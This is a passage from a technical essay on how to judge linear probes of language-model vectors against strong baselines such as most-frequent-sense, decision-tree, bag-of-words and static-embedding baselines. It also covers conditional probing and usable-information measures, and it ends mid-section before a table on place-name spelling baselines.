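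That is a serious omission for SemCor. In the ten-sentence samples that Garí Soler and Apidianaki drew from SemCor, the most frequent sense of a polysemous word covered 71% of the sentences on average. A score of 71 on SemCor therefore doesn't establish that DeBERTa beats the baseline, though it doesn't show a tie either, because the words and the averaging differ. The Oxford result is more convincing because frequent and rare senses have similar numbers of examples there. The words in the comparison have about three senses on average, so always choosing the same sense for a word would probably be right less than half the time. But Teglia and colleagues point out that the dictionary's examples may be less varied than ordinary text, and they found that examples of different senses were much easier to tell apart there than in SemCor.

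Nearest-centroid classifiers are also at a disadvantage against this baseline because they treat all of a word's senses as equally likely in advance, while the baseline uses only how common each sense is. A centroid classifier could therefore lose to the baseline even if the vectors carried a good deal of information about senses. Logistic regression can account for how common each label is because it fits a constant for each one.

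Johansson (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?*, trained a separate logistic regression probe for each of 37 Swedish words, using BERT's vector for the target word. The probes' average accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first sense listed in the Swedish lexicon SALDO. But SALDO doesn't order its senses by frequency, so the first sense is only a stand-in for the most frequent one. For the verb "handla", the first sense was correct in 11% of the test sentences, so another sense must have been more common.

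Johansson's scores for the individual words put an upper limit on the accuracy of a real most-frequent-sense baseline. If the first sense is right for a share p of a word's sentences, any other constant answer is right for at most 1 − p of them, so the best constant answer scores no more than the larger of p and 1 − p. Averaged over the 37 words, this limit is 71.1%. The probe therefore leads any most-frequent-sense baseline by at least 22 points, compared with its 44-point lead over SALDO's first sense. Part of the lead can be achieved without a language model, since a linear classifier that used only which words occurred around the target scored 80.8%.

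Errors in the labels can also change a model's lead over the most-frequent-sense baseline. Philippov and colleagues graded the same predictions against three successive versions of the sense labels. The baseline's score rose from 58.9% to 61.3% and then 61.6%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 85.4% to 91.8% and then 95.6%, so its lead grew from 26.5 to 34.0 points. The last round of corrections probably favored GPT-5.5 somewhat, because lexicographers reviewed only labels that several versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. But two models from other companies also gained 2.8 and 3.3 points in that round, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

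### When a classifier behaves like its baseline

A score close to the most-frequent-sense baseline can mean that a classifier is giving nearly everything the same label. Başar and colleagues applied the centroid method to "may" in a dataset with 875 epistemic and 134 root examples, where always answering "epistemic" scores 86.7%. With GPT-2's vectors, the classifier reached 89% accuracy, but it labeled nearly every example "epistemic", finding 99% of the epistemic uses and only 26% of the root uses.

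The same dataset has 637 epistemic and 417 root examples of "must", so always answering "epistemic" scores 60.4%. The classifier using GPT-2's vectors scored only 44%, because it labelled nearly every example as root, the usual sense of "must" in written American English.

On a third set of sentences, the same method applied to GPT-2's vectors scored 96% for "may" and 97% for "must". Other researchers had written these 160 sentences for an experiment, with 40 for each sense of each word, so a constant answer scores 50%. GPT-2 probably did better here than on the larger dataset because the helpful context comes before the modal verb, and GPT-2 reads from left to right. In the larger dataset each sentence stands alone, so "may" might have little context before it. RoBERTa, which uses context on both sides, scored 98% and 90% on the larger dataset. GPT-2's weak result there is therefore poor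 evidence that it can't separate the senses.

Researchers can remove the baseline's advantage by balancing the test data. *Perturbation* (2026) uses 100 examples of each ambiguous word, spread equally over its senses. "Square" has four senses in that dataset, so always choosing the same sense would be right for 25% of its examples. However, accuracy on balanced data doesn't indicate how a classifier would do on ordinary text, where one sense usually dominates. Reporting accuracy separately for the less common senses avoids that problem and also exposes a weakness in current systems. Navigli (2026) notes in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that language models now match specialised systems overall but still often get less common senses wrong.

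### Label, word and context in one comparison

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, ran an especially clean comparison, although their labels concern emphasis in speech, not word meaning. A program had labeled each word in English audiobooks with one of three levels of emphasis, based on the pitch, loudness and timing of the recording. The task was to predict the level from the text alone.

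They trained the same linear probe on the static input embeddings of the language model Qwen3.8 27B and on its contextual representations at the best layer. The table shows the percentage accuracy on about 90,000 test words, for the three levels and for a simpler task that merges the upper two.

| Predictor | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label baseline | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Word-majority baseline | 62.0 | 80.7 |
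| Linear probe on input embeddings | 62.9 | 81.2 |
| Linear probe on contextual representations | 66.7 | 82.3 |

On the three-level task, the contextual probe beats the majority label by 18.7 points. The word-majority baseline, a lookup table of the level each word usually gets ("the" rarely carries emphasis, for instance), accounts for 14.0 of those points. The input embeddings add 0.9 and the contextual representations another 3.8. The probe and its training data were the same for both kinds of vector, so those 3.8 points are due to the vectors. On the two-level task, the contextual probe beats the majority label by 30.3 points but the word-majority baseline by only 1.6.

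Only 1,341 of the test words, about 1.5%, did not occur in the training data, so even a perfect fallback for them could have raised the baseline by at most 1.5 points.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also controlled for word identity. They selected 948 word types that occur at least ten times in the test data and are emphasised in some occurrences but not others. For each type, they used AUROC to measure how well a probe ranked the emphasised tokens above the rest. A lookup table gives every token of a type the same rank, so it scores 0.5, no better than guessing. The probe on input embeddings scored 0.52 and the contextual probe 0.69. A classifier given only the word's position in the sentence scored 0.54, so position explains little of the contextual probe's result.

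The contextual representations therefore contain information about emphasis that depends on the sentence, but a language model may not be needed to supply it. A small recurrent network that processes the whole sentence scored 66.6% when each word type had just a fixed random vector, practically the same as the linear probe on Qwen's contextual representations. The network can combine the words itself, whereas the linear probe takes one vector at a time and can use context only if the language model has already put it into that vector.

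A gain of 4.7 points over the word-majority baseline may seem small, but part of the emphasis depends on the reader and can't be predicted from text at all. When two people read the same text, their labels agreed for 63.8% of the words. Suppose that readers give a word label l with probability pₗ, independently of one another. Two readers then agree with probability Σpₗ², while the best possible guess from the text is right with probability max pₗ. These are related by

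Σpₗ² ≤ max pₗ ≤ √(Σpₗ²)

On average, then, the best possible accuracy from text is between 63.8% and 79.9%. This leaves room for an improvement of at most 17.9 points over the word-majority baseline. The contextual probe achieves about a quarter of that improvement, or a larger share if the true limit is below 79.9%.

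## Decision trees and other simple models as baselines

A log-frequency classifier applies a single cut-off, so it misses labels that don't become steadily more or less common as frequency rises, and labels that depend on word length or other simple features. A decision tree can use several cut-offs and several features, still without any information from the language model.

### How trees divide words

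A decision tree starts with all the training words in one group and splits it at a threshold on one feature, such as "more than 20 million occurrences" or "longer than six letters". It splits the resulting groups in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of groups. A new word goes through the same tests until it reaches one of the final groups, called leaves. The prediction is the most common label among the training words in that leaf or, for ratings, their average.

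At each step, the training program tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the groups most uniform. For ratings, this is the split with the smallest squared differences between the ratings and their group's average. For two labels, a common measure is the Gini impurity

G = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that has the first label. G is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The program minimises the average G of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

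With enough splits, a tree can put almost every training word in its own leaf and reproduce the labels without learning a pattern that applies to other words. Random forests reduce this problem by training many trees on random samples of the words, usually with a random selection of features at each split. The forest then averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) uses majority voting in the forests it trains as probes.

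Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. It starts from a constant prediction, and each new tree t is fitted to the errors that remain:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν tₘ(x)

The learning rate ν keeps each tree's correction small, so no single tree can fit much noise. *Alejandro Mosquera at SemEval-2021 Task 1* (Mosquera, 2021) used 500 trees with at most 30 leaves each and ν = 0.01. Even a tree that predicted the remaining errors perfectly would shrink them by only 1%, but 500 such trees would shrink them by more than 99%.

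The usual features are a word's frequency, its length in letters or syllables, its part of speech and its number of senses in a dictionary. The number of senses is information about meaning, supplied by lexicographers, so a baseline that includes it is harder to beat. Such a baseline can't be used when the probe has to predict the number of senses itself.

### A label that only middle-frequency words have

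Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of rare, mid-frequency and common words, and only the mid-frequency words have some label. A single cut on log frequency can classify at most 67% of the words correctly. If it separates the rare words from the rest and predicts the label for the rest, it gets the common words wrong, and if it separates the common words instead, it gets the rare ones wrong. Always answering "no" also scores 67%, so frequency appears useless even though it completely determines the label.

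A decision tree needs two cuts. Before the first cut, p is 1/3 and G is 0.444. The first cut separates the rare words, with G = 0, from a group twice as large with G = 0.5, which lowers the weighted average to 0.333. Accuracy is still 67%, but the groups are more uniform, so the program keeps the split. The second cut separates the middle words from the common ones and raises accuracy to 100%.

A linear probe can also reach 100% if the vectors encode the three frequency bands in separate directions, because it can give the middle band's direction a positive weight and the others zero. Two directions can be enough. Let z be the log frequency, rescaled so that the bands lie around −1, 0 and 1. If the vectors contain both z and z², the probe can compute 0.5 − z², which is positive only for the middle band. The probe then beats the linear frequency baseline by 33 points without using anything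 about meaning, but it does not beat the tree.

If the vectors encoded frequency only as a position along a straight line, the probe would be stuck at 67% too. There is good evidence that vectors encode frequency in some form. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) notes that typically the direction along which word embeddings vary most corresponds roughly to frequency, and ridge regression relies most on such directions. Whether the vectors also separate the middle of the frequency scale from both ends will depend on the model, but with a tree baseline we don't need to know whether they do.

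### Predicting how difficult a word is

The best public comparison of trees with language models comes from a competition, *SemEval-2021 Task 1* (Shardlow, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Crowd workers rated the difficulty of words in sentences from the Bible, the European Parliament and biomedical articles, and teams predicted each word's average rating in its sentence. Teams had 7,662 single-word items for training and submitted predictions for 917 others. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so memorising training words did not help.

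The ranking used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when predictions and ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation is not lowered by predictions being uniformly too high or too spread out. For example, the fifth-placed system had a correlation of 0.778 but an R² of 0.381. The table shows the correlations on the 917 test items.

| Predictor | Input | Correlation |
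|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Log frequency | 0.529 |
| Linear regression | Mosquera's 51 features | 0.760 |
| Random forest | Mosquera's 51 features | 0.766 |
| Gradient boosting | Mosquera's 51 features | 0.779 |
| Best system, built on BERT and RoBERTa | The word and its sentence | 0.789 |

The best system leads log frequency by 0.260 but gradient boosting by only 0.010. Even that small lead is uncertain, because the top ten systems were within 0.018 of one another, and Shardlow and colleagues point out that a different random split might have changed their order.

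The strong baseline gains much more from its features than from its trees. Replacing log frequency with 51 features raised the score of linear regression by 0.231, and replacing linear regression with boosting added another 0.019. Of the features, 22 count how often the word occurs in various collections or how many documents or films contain it. Others, such as the age at which people learn the word and its concreteness rating, are hardly surface features. One is the word's score in an existing lexicon of word complexity, which is close to the target itself. Nine more measure the readability of the whole sentence, and Mosquera suggests that they help the model recognise which of the three sources the sentence comes from. A probe that only tied with this baseline could still be using information about meaning, because the baseline's features contain some too.

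The top two transformer systems were ensembles of fine-tuned language models, not linear probes. The winner averaged several BERT and RoBERTa models, giving 80% of the weight to those trained on the word and 20% to those trained on its context. Fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, which a linear probe leaves frozen. The scores therefore measure how well a language model can learn to predict difficulty, not how much information about difficulty its vectors already contained.

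They still give some idea of what to expect from a probe. Fine-tuning can learn whatever a linear probe on the final vectors can, and it can also improve the vectors, so a probe would probably score below 0.789, with little or no lead over Mosquera's trees. But a tie wouldn't show that the vectors contain only the information in the 51 features, since two predictors can get the same score using different information.

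Combining the two kinds of input should help if they contain different information. The fourth-placed team trained gradient boosting on hand-made features, static embeddings and features from five language models, and scored 0.778, no better than Mosquera did without language models. In *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 1*, Zaharia, Cercel and Dascalu (2021) also combined transformers with hand-made features and scored 0.73. In *CLULEX at SemEval-2021 Task 1*, Smolenska, Kolb and colleagues (2021) got their best result from linguistic features plus word embeddings, but a simpler feature set did about as well. These systems differ in too many ways to isolate what the vectors add, but none of the results suggests that they add a lot.

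### The same words with and without vectors

*UTFPR at SemEval-2021 Task 1* (Paetzold, 2021) comes closest to a full comparison on the same words. Paetzold trained several kinds of model on frequency alone, then on frequency, length and number of senses, and finally on those three features plus a 768-number vector from a frozen BERT. The table gives the models' correlations on 421 words that the task's organisers had released for trial runs. A support vector machine, another standard method, can also fit curved relationships.

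| Model | Frequency | Frequency, length and senses | The same plus BERT's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| Random forest | 0.599 | 0.684 | 0.693 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.597 | 0.703 | 0.732 |
| Support vector machine | 0.597 | 0.675 | 0.755 |

With frequency alone, the trees do no better than a straight line. Difficulty seems to fall fairly steadily as frequency rises, so nothing like the middle-frequency problem arises here. The trees do better than the linear model when both also have length and number of senses, mostly because of the senses. Adding the number of senses to frequency and length raised the score for boosted trees from 0.626 to 0.703, but for ridge regression only from 0.602 to 0.622. Perhaps the number of senses affects difficulty differently for rare words than for common ones, which a weighted sum can't express.

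The choice of baseline therefore changes how much the vectors appear to add. Ridge regression with the BERT vector beats ridge regression without it by 0.109, but beats gradient boosting without it by only 0.028. Gradient boosting achieves about three quarters of the first gain by combining only three simple features.

BERT's vectors probably do help, since adding them raised the support vector machine's score by 0.080, to 0.052 above the best model without them. But Paetzold selected features and models on these same 421 words, and the support vector machine scored only 0.688 on the official test. Paetzold also reports no result for the vectors alone, so the study lacks an ordinary linear probe.

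As with counts of senses, the strength of a frequency baseline depends on the choice of texts. Across 12 collections of film and television subtitles, the correlation between frequency and difficulty ranged from 0.547 to 0.609. It was highest for family films, a collection of 2.9 million words, and only 0.570 for the full set of 38 million words. A researcher who picked the largest collection by default would have made the baseline weaker and any probe's lead over it larger.

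Feature-based models remained competitive after 2021. According to *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026), the best systems in a 2024 competition on word difficulty in ten languages either prompted large language models or used only word-level features. The competition had little training data, which favours simple models. *RALS* (2026), a set of resources for simplifying Romanian text, uses ridge regression on hand-made features as its baseline, partly because that approach did well in the 2024 competition.

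### Static embeddings as a baseline

Another option is to train the same probe on static embeddings. These contain much more information than surface features do, because models like fastText learn them from the contexts in which words appear. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) uses ridge regression on fastText vectors to predict ratings of German words for properties such as emotional tone, concreteness and age of acquisition. The average R² was 0.67, with a range of 0.50 to 0.82.

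A contextual probe with an R² of 0.67 on those words would probably look impressive beside log frequency, yet it would be no better than fastText. A tie with fastText suggests only that processing the sentence added nothing the probe could use for this label. The contextual vectors may still encode meaning, since the static vectors encode a good deal about it. A tie with a frequency baseline is more damaging to the claim that the contextual vectors encode meaning, because counts contain no direct information about what a word means.

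In an early comparison of this kind, context helped less with meaning than with grammar. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained the same small network on contextual vectors and on the static vectors they were computed from. For ELMo, context raised the F1 score for grammatical relations between words from 80.4 to 93.9. One of the semantic tasks was to predict properties of the participants in an event, such as whether Mary was aware of what she was doing in "Mary pushed John". On this task, context raised the score from 80.1 to 84.8 on one dataset and from 82.1 to 83.1 on another. BERT-large scored 84.1 on the second dataset.

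Context removed 69% of the errors on grammatical relations but only 24% and 6% of those on the two semantic datasets, so the high starting points don't explain the difference. These results are old, and the probes were two-layer networks, so a linear probe on a current model might give different results.

ELMo's score did rise a lot on one semantic task, from 55.7 to 77.8. The task is to classify the relationship between two things in a sentence, such as cause and effect. But many of these relationships are obvious from a single nearby word, such as "caused". When Tenney and colleagues gave the static baseline a bag of words, which is an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it made up more than 70% of the difference.

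### Bags of words

Bag-of-words baselines are most common when each label applies to a whole text. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expresses. They used 4,000 descriptions, 800 of them for testing, and averaged the model's vectors over each text. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time.

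Baselines that don't use the model's layers achieve most of the probe's 54-point lead over guessing, which would score 10%. Logistic regression on TF-IDF, a bag of words that gives more weight to words found in few texts, scored 54.6%. A probe on the model's static input embeddings scored 54.5%.

It is no coincidence that the two shallow baselines are so close, because a linear probe on averaged static embeddings is itself a bag-of-words model. If a text has n tokens and word v occurs cᵥ times, then

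w · (1/n) Σᵢ e(xᵢ) = Σᵥ (cᵥ/n) (w · e(v))

where xᵢ is the i-th token and e(v) is the embedding of v. Each word contributes a fixed score, w · e(v), in proportion to how often it occurs, and word order has no effect. The remaining 9 points, or 72 of the 800 test descriptions, are the part of the layer-11 result that neither baseline can match.

The probe's lead over TF-IDF also shrinks as the emotions get closer in meaning. In pairwise tests, where guessing would score about 50%, the probe beat TF-IDF by 10.5 points on "furious" and "grateful" and by 3.7 on "angry" and "furious". On "afraid" and "terrified" it scored 60.3%, slightly below TF-IDF's 61.4%. The model's layers contributed nothing measurable on this pair, the closest in meaning, but that may be because people use the two labels almost interchangeably.

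Test items with misleading words can show whether a probe depends on the same cues as a bag of words. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted what a user's request requires of a language model. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and a bag of words 83.3%. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the bag of words 38.6%. The gap doubled, which is good evidence that the probe used information beyond individual words. But the probe's score also fell by 34 points, so it may also have relied partly on the wording.

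### A few features against thousands

Bollepally and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the classifier. A nearest-centroid classifier using the same layer-11 vectors scored 52.1%, below both shallow baselines. Logistic regression scored 11.5 points higher on those vectors, a larger gap than its lead over TF-IDF. Any comparison that changes both the classifier and the input risks attributing the effect of one to the other.

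Boosted trees on three features are a more flexible method than a linear probe on 768 numbers, but the probe has far more inputs. The baseline should be flexible because it is meant to establish how much of the label surface features can predict. A method that misses part of this, as the single cut did in the middle-frequency example, makes the baseline too weak. The same argument doesn't justify an equally flexible probe, which would memorise more.

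A probe's many inputs can hurt its accuracy when training data is scarce. Bollepally and colleagues' probe scored 63.6% with 320 training examples per emotion, but 58.7% with 80. A tree on three features has much less to learn, so on a short word list it may beat a probe even when the probe's vectors contain more information.

With plenty of data, the extra inputs become an advantage, though not always for the intended reason. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of human and AI-written texts and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. One feature inside the language model separated the two groups fairly well, apparently by responding to punctuation. A decision tree could find that cue only if its features included the last character. A tree baseline therefore rules out only the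 surface explanations that its author included as features.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the input from that of the classifier is to train each type of classifier on each type of input. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) does this for models of DNA, across 57 datasets. Its baseline counts short stretches of DNA, much as a bag of words counts words. Random forests and linear probes trained on these counts differed by an average of 0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On the vectors of one model, NTv3, the linear probe led by an average of 0.009, which could be due to chance. The choice between trees and linear probes therefore made little difference for these two inputs, though results for the other models were more mixed.

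Kantamneni and colleagues compared five methods on the vectors of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Logistic regression was most often the best, ahead of XGBoost, a neural network and two simpler methods. A likely reason it beat XGBoost is that decision trees test one number at a time. If a property lies along a direction that mixes hundreds of the vector's numbers, a linear probe can compute it with one weighted sum, but trees have to approximate that sum in many small steps. Similarly, the BERT vector improved Paetzold's ridge regression by 0.109 but the random forest by only 0.009.

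A linear model is usually a sensible choice for vectors, and a tree for a handful of features. Using each where it works best isn't unfair in itself, but putting more effort into one than the other can be. Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. In one comparison, probes on these features beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers added a better baseline, which learned how much weight to give each token.

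Their main safeguard was to tune every method, choose the best one on validation data and only then look at its test score. They asked whether adding the new method to the existing set improved that score. For words, this would mean tuning linear regression, forests and boosting on the surface features, using the development set to choose the best of them, and measuring how much the probe improves on it.

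## What the difference between probe and baseline measures

The usual way to measure how much a probe improves on a baseline is to subtract one score from the other:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Here X is the text, φ(X) is the vector that the language model computes from it, B is the baseline's input, and Perf is the test score of a predictor trained on the input in brackets. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) calls this comparison baselined probing. Even when the difference is zero, the vectors may contain information that the baseline lacks, because the two predictors may get different items right.

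### An example where subtraction fails

Suppose the task is to decide whether each word in a text has a concrete or an abstract sense there. The two labels are equally common, and 90% of tokens carry their word's usual label. A baseline that always gives each word its usual label is 90% accurate.

Now suppose that the language model's vector is a single number, r. It is 0 when a token has its word's usual label. For the exceptions, it is +1 if the sense is concrete and −1 if it is abstract. A probe on r gets every exception right, which is 10% of the tokens. For the other 90%, its input is always 0, so it gives them all the same label and gets half of them right (assuming the labels are evenly split there too). Its total is 10 + 45 = 55%, and subtracting the baseline's 90% gives −35 points.

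Yet r contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Let b be the word's usual label, +1 for concrete and −1 for abstract. A linear probe given both b and r can compute b + 2r. For usual tokens r is 0, so the sum is b. For exceptions r is the opposite of b, so the sum is −b, the correct label. The combined probe scores 100%, 10 points above the baseline.

Real vectors are less extreme, but negative differences do occur. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will avoid a given ingredient in a dish. A baseline that guesses from how often the model avoids each ingredient scores 77.4%. At the output end of the network, a linear probe scores 9.0 points below this baseline, and a neural probe scores 1.0 point above it. The difference alone doesn't show whether the linear probe found nothing new, or found something new but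 lost more of what the baseline already had.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues' solution is to give the baseline's information to both predictors:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets join two lists of numbers into one, and the 0 stands for a list of zeros that replaces the vector. In the example, this difference is 100 − 90 = 10 points. The vectors no longer lose points for lacking information that the baseline provides, and they gain none for repeating it.

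The result still depends on the type of probe. Suppose the vector only flags exceptions, with f = 1 for an exception and f = 0 otherwise. Together, b and f determine every label, which is the usual one when f is 0 and the opposite when f is 1. But no weighted sum of b and f can reproduce these labels, because f would have to lower the sum for words that are usually concrete and raise it for words that are usually abstract. The two effects cancel, so logistic regression gives f a weight of zero and the conditional gain is 0 points. Calling every flagged token abstract would be right for half the exceptions and raise accuracy to 95%, but would increase the error that logistic regression minimises. A decision tree or a small neural network could score 100% with the same two inputs.

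*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) calls information synergistic if it emerges only when two sources are present together. The flag's information about the label is purely synergistic, since the flag gives no information about the label without b.

A model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip each other's, gives a similar result. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) gave a linear probe a summary of who had placed a disc on each square, ignoring later flips. The probe predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 76.8% accuracy, and adding the model's vectors did not improve accuracy (76.7%). But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", as seen by the player about to move, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%.

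So the vectors contain nearly the whole board. But to get a disc's colour, the probe must combine "mine or theirs" with whose turn it is. The colour that "mine" refers to reverses with the turn, and a weighted sum can't express this reversal either. A neural probe given only the vectors reached 89% accuracy on the colours.

### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues base their method on a theory of usable information from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The theory starts from a chosen set V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing an input R is

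H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)]

where f(Y | R) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label, and E is the average over all items. The unit is bits. With two equally common labels and no input, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that an input makes possible, and the conditional version measures the reduction when the baseline's input is already available:

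I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

In the example, the usual label leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If V contains only logistic regressions, adding r removes all 0.47 bits and adding the flag removes none. If V contains every possible function, adding either one removes all 0.47 bits.

These definitions also show when subtraction is safe. Conditional information minus the subtraction result is

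H_V(Y | φ(X)) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

which is what the baseline would add to the vectors. It can't be negative, because a predictor with both inputs can always ignore B. Given enough data and the same type of predictor throughout, subtraction can therefore understate what the vectors add but not overstate it. A clear lead over the baseline is also a lead under conditional probing, while a tie or a deficit may hide a gain.

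Xu and colleagues show that if the predictors are linear and their errors are normally distributed with fixed variance, −log f is the squared error plus a constant, and usable information is proportional to R². Under these assumptions, conditional probing of ratings measures the increase in R² from adding the vectors to a regression that already has the baseline's inputs.

### Part of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

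Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer of ELMo has a small lead on parts of speech because it makes words easier to identify. Conditional probing can test this by using ELMo's static input embeddings as the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes to predict 17 part-of-speech tags in English text. Subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score showed that ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits of information beyond the embeddings and its second layer added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the first layer's lead over the second from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

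The two measures lead to different conclusions about the late layers of RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. The table shows how many bits of information each layer adds to the embeddings, calculated from the study's uncertainty figures. The second task is to label a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

| Layer | Part of speech, subtraction | Part of speech, conditional | Relation, subtraction | Relation, conditional |
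|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Subtraction shows a fifth of the added part-of-speech information disappearing between layers 4 and 12, while conditional probing shows a loss of only 3%. The late layers mostly lose information that the embeddings already had and keep the information from context. Conditioning also reduces the decline for grammatical relations but doesn't remove it. It makes no difference to the trend across layers for recognising names or judging the sentiment of a sentence.

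None of these differences comes close to the 45 points in the constructed example, because RoBERTa's layers keep most of what the embeddings contain. Subtraction will often be a decent approximation for contextual representations, especially in early layers. The estimates also contain some noise, since adding the embeddings to layer 4 raised the estimated uncertainty about sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, which would be impossible with unlimited data.

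### Can a vector contain more information than its text?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask how much information a vector adds. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that in one important sense it doesn't. They define the information in a representation R about a label T as the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

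where H is the uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor, with no limit on its complexity. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a text can increase its mutual information with anything. BERT's vectors are calculated from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They almost certainly don't contain less either. Two different sentences will practically never get identical vectors, so one could in principle work out the sentence from its vectors. The mutual information is therefore the same for the sentence and for BERT, whatever BERT has learned.

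Comparing BERT with a baseline has the same problem. With perfect probes, BERT's lead over a baseline given only the word would equal the information the sentence adds to the word. That amount is a property of English, so it would be the same for any model that gives every input a different vector.

When labels apply to word types, each word has only one label. For example, WordNet lists a fixed number of senses for each spelling. Any set of vectors that differ from word to word therefore has the maximum possible mutual information with the number of senses, even if the vectors are random. But a probe trained on random vectors would be useless for predicting the number of senses of new words.

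Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weaker one only underestimates the mutual information. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. Multilingual BERT's embeddings had more information about parts of speech than fastText's static ones in only five of eleven languages. The gain was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty, and −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain in mutual information can't be negative, so the Turkish figure must come from probes that fell short of the ideal, which means that even with 50 networks per estimate, the experiment partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

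Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that probes should measure mutual information. They borrow an example from Xu and colleagues in which an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is of much use to a reader. Decryption creates usable information through computation. A language model can do the same by turning a sentence into vectors from which a simple function can extract a word's sense, and a probe measures how accessible that information is.

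Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They acknowledged that BERT might make information easier to extract, but objected that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction. Usable information defines it by limiting the functions a probe may use. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead:

I_θ(R → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

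Here d is a set of labelled examples, and H_θ is the average uncertainty of a learner that has updated its beliefs on only those examples. The quantity is zero before the learner sees any examples and approaches usable information with unlimited data, but it can be negative in between. With very few examples, the learner did worse with BERT's vectors than without them, because it fitted noise in their many dimensions. The same could happen with short lists of labelled words.

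The reply succeeds, but only if "encodes" means that a linear function of the vectors predicts the labels of new words better than the baseline does. Choosing linear functions then assumes something about how the model stores the information, and the Othello colours show that this assumption can be wrong even when the information is there.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.05 in R² is small if the sentences would allow a gain of 0.50, and nearly perfect if they would allow only 0.06. Garg therefore compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from everything the model received. For ratings and other numerical labels, they are

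floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where T is the label, O the simple inputs, I the full input, and Var(T | O) the variance that remains in T when O is known. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Despite its name, the floor is not a minimum. A probe can score below it, and U is then negative.

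Garg estimates a floor by training ridge regression, a neural network and two kinds of gradient-boosted trees on the simple inputs, picking the model that does best on validation data, and scoring it once on held-out data. The floor is therefore often the score of a tree baseline.

Similar values of U can correspond to very different raw scores. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, probes had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The simple inputs alone gave 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The probes recovered 57% of the headroom on the first and 52% on the second.

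Conditional gains have the same problem. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity they needed for the task. When the simulated studies became noisier, there was less to find, and the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The conditional gain fell too, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the share recovered (the gain divided by the headroom) stayed at 95%, so the lower gain did not indicate a worse representation.

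### How much a place's name reveals about its location

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama-2's vectors for names could predict where places are, when people lived, and when works appeared. Garg asked how much of this the spelling of the names alone could explain. The baseline, or floor, makes these predictions from counts of every sequence of two to four characters in a name, without a language model. The table shows R² for the floor and for the published probes on the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

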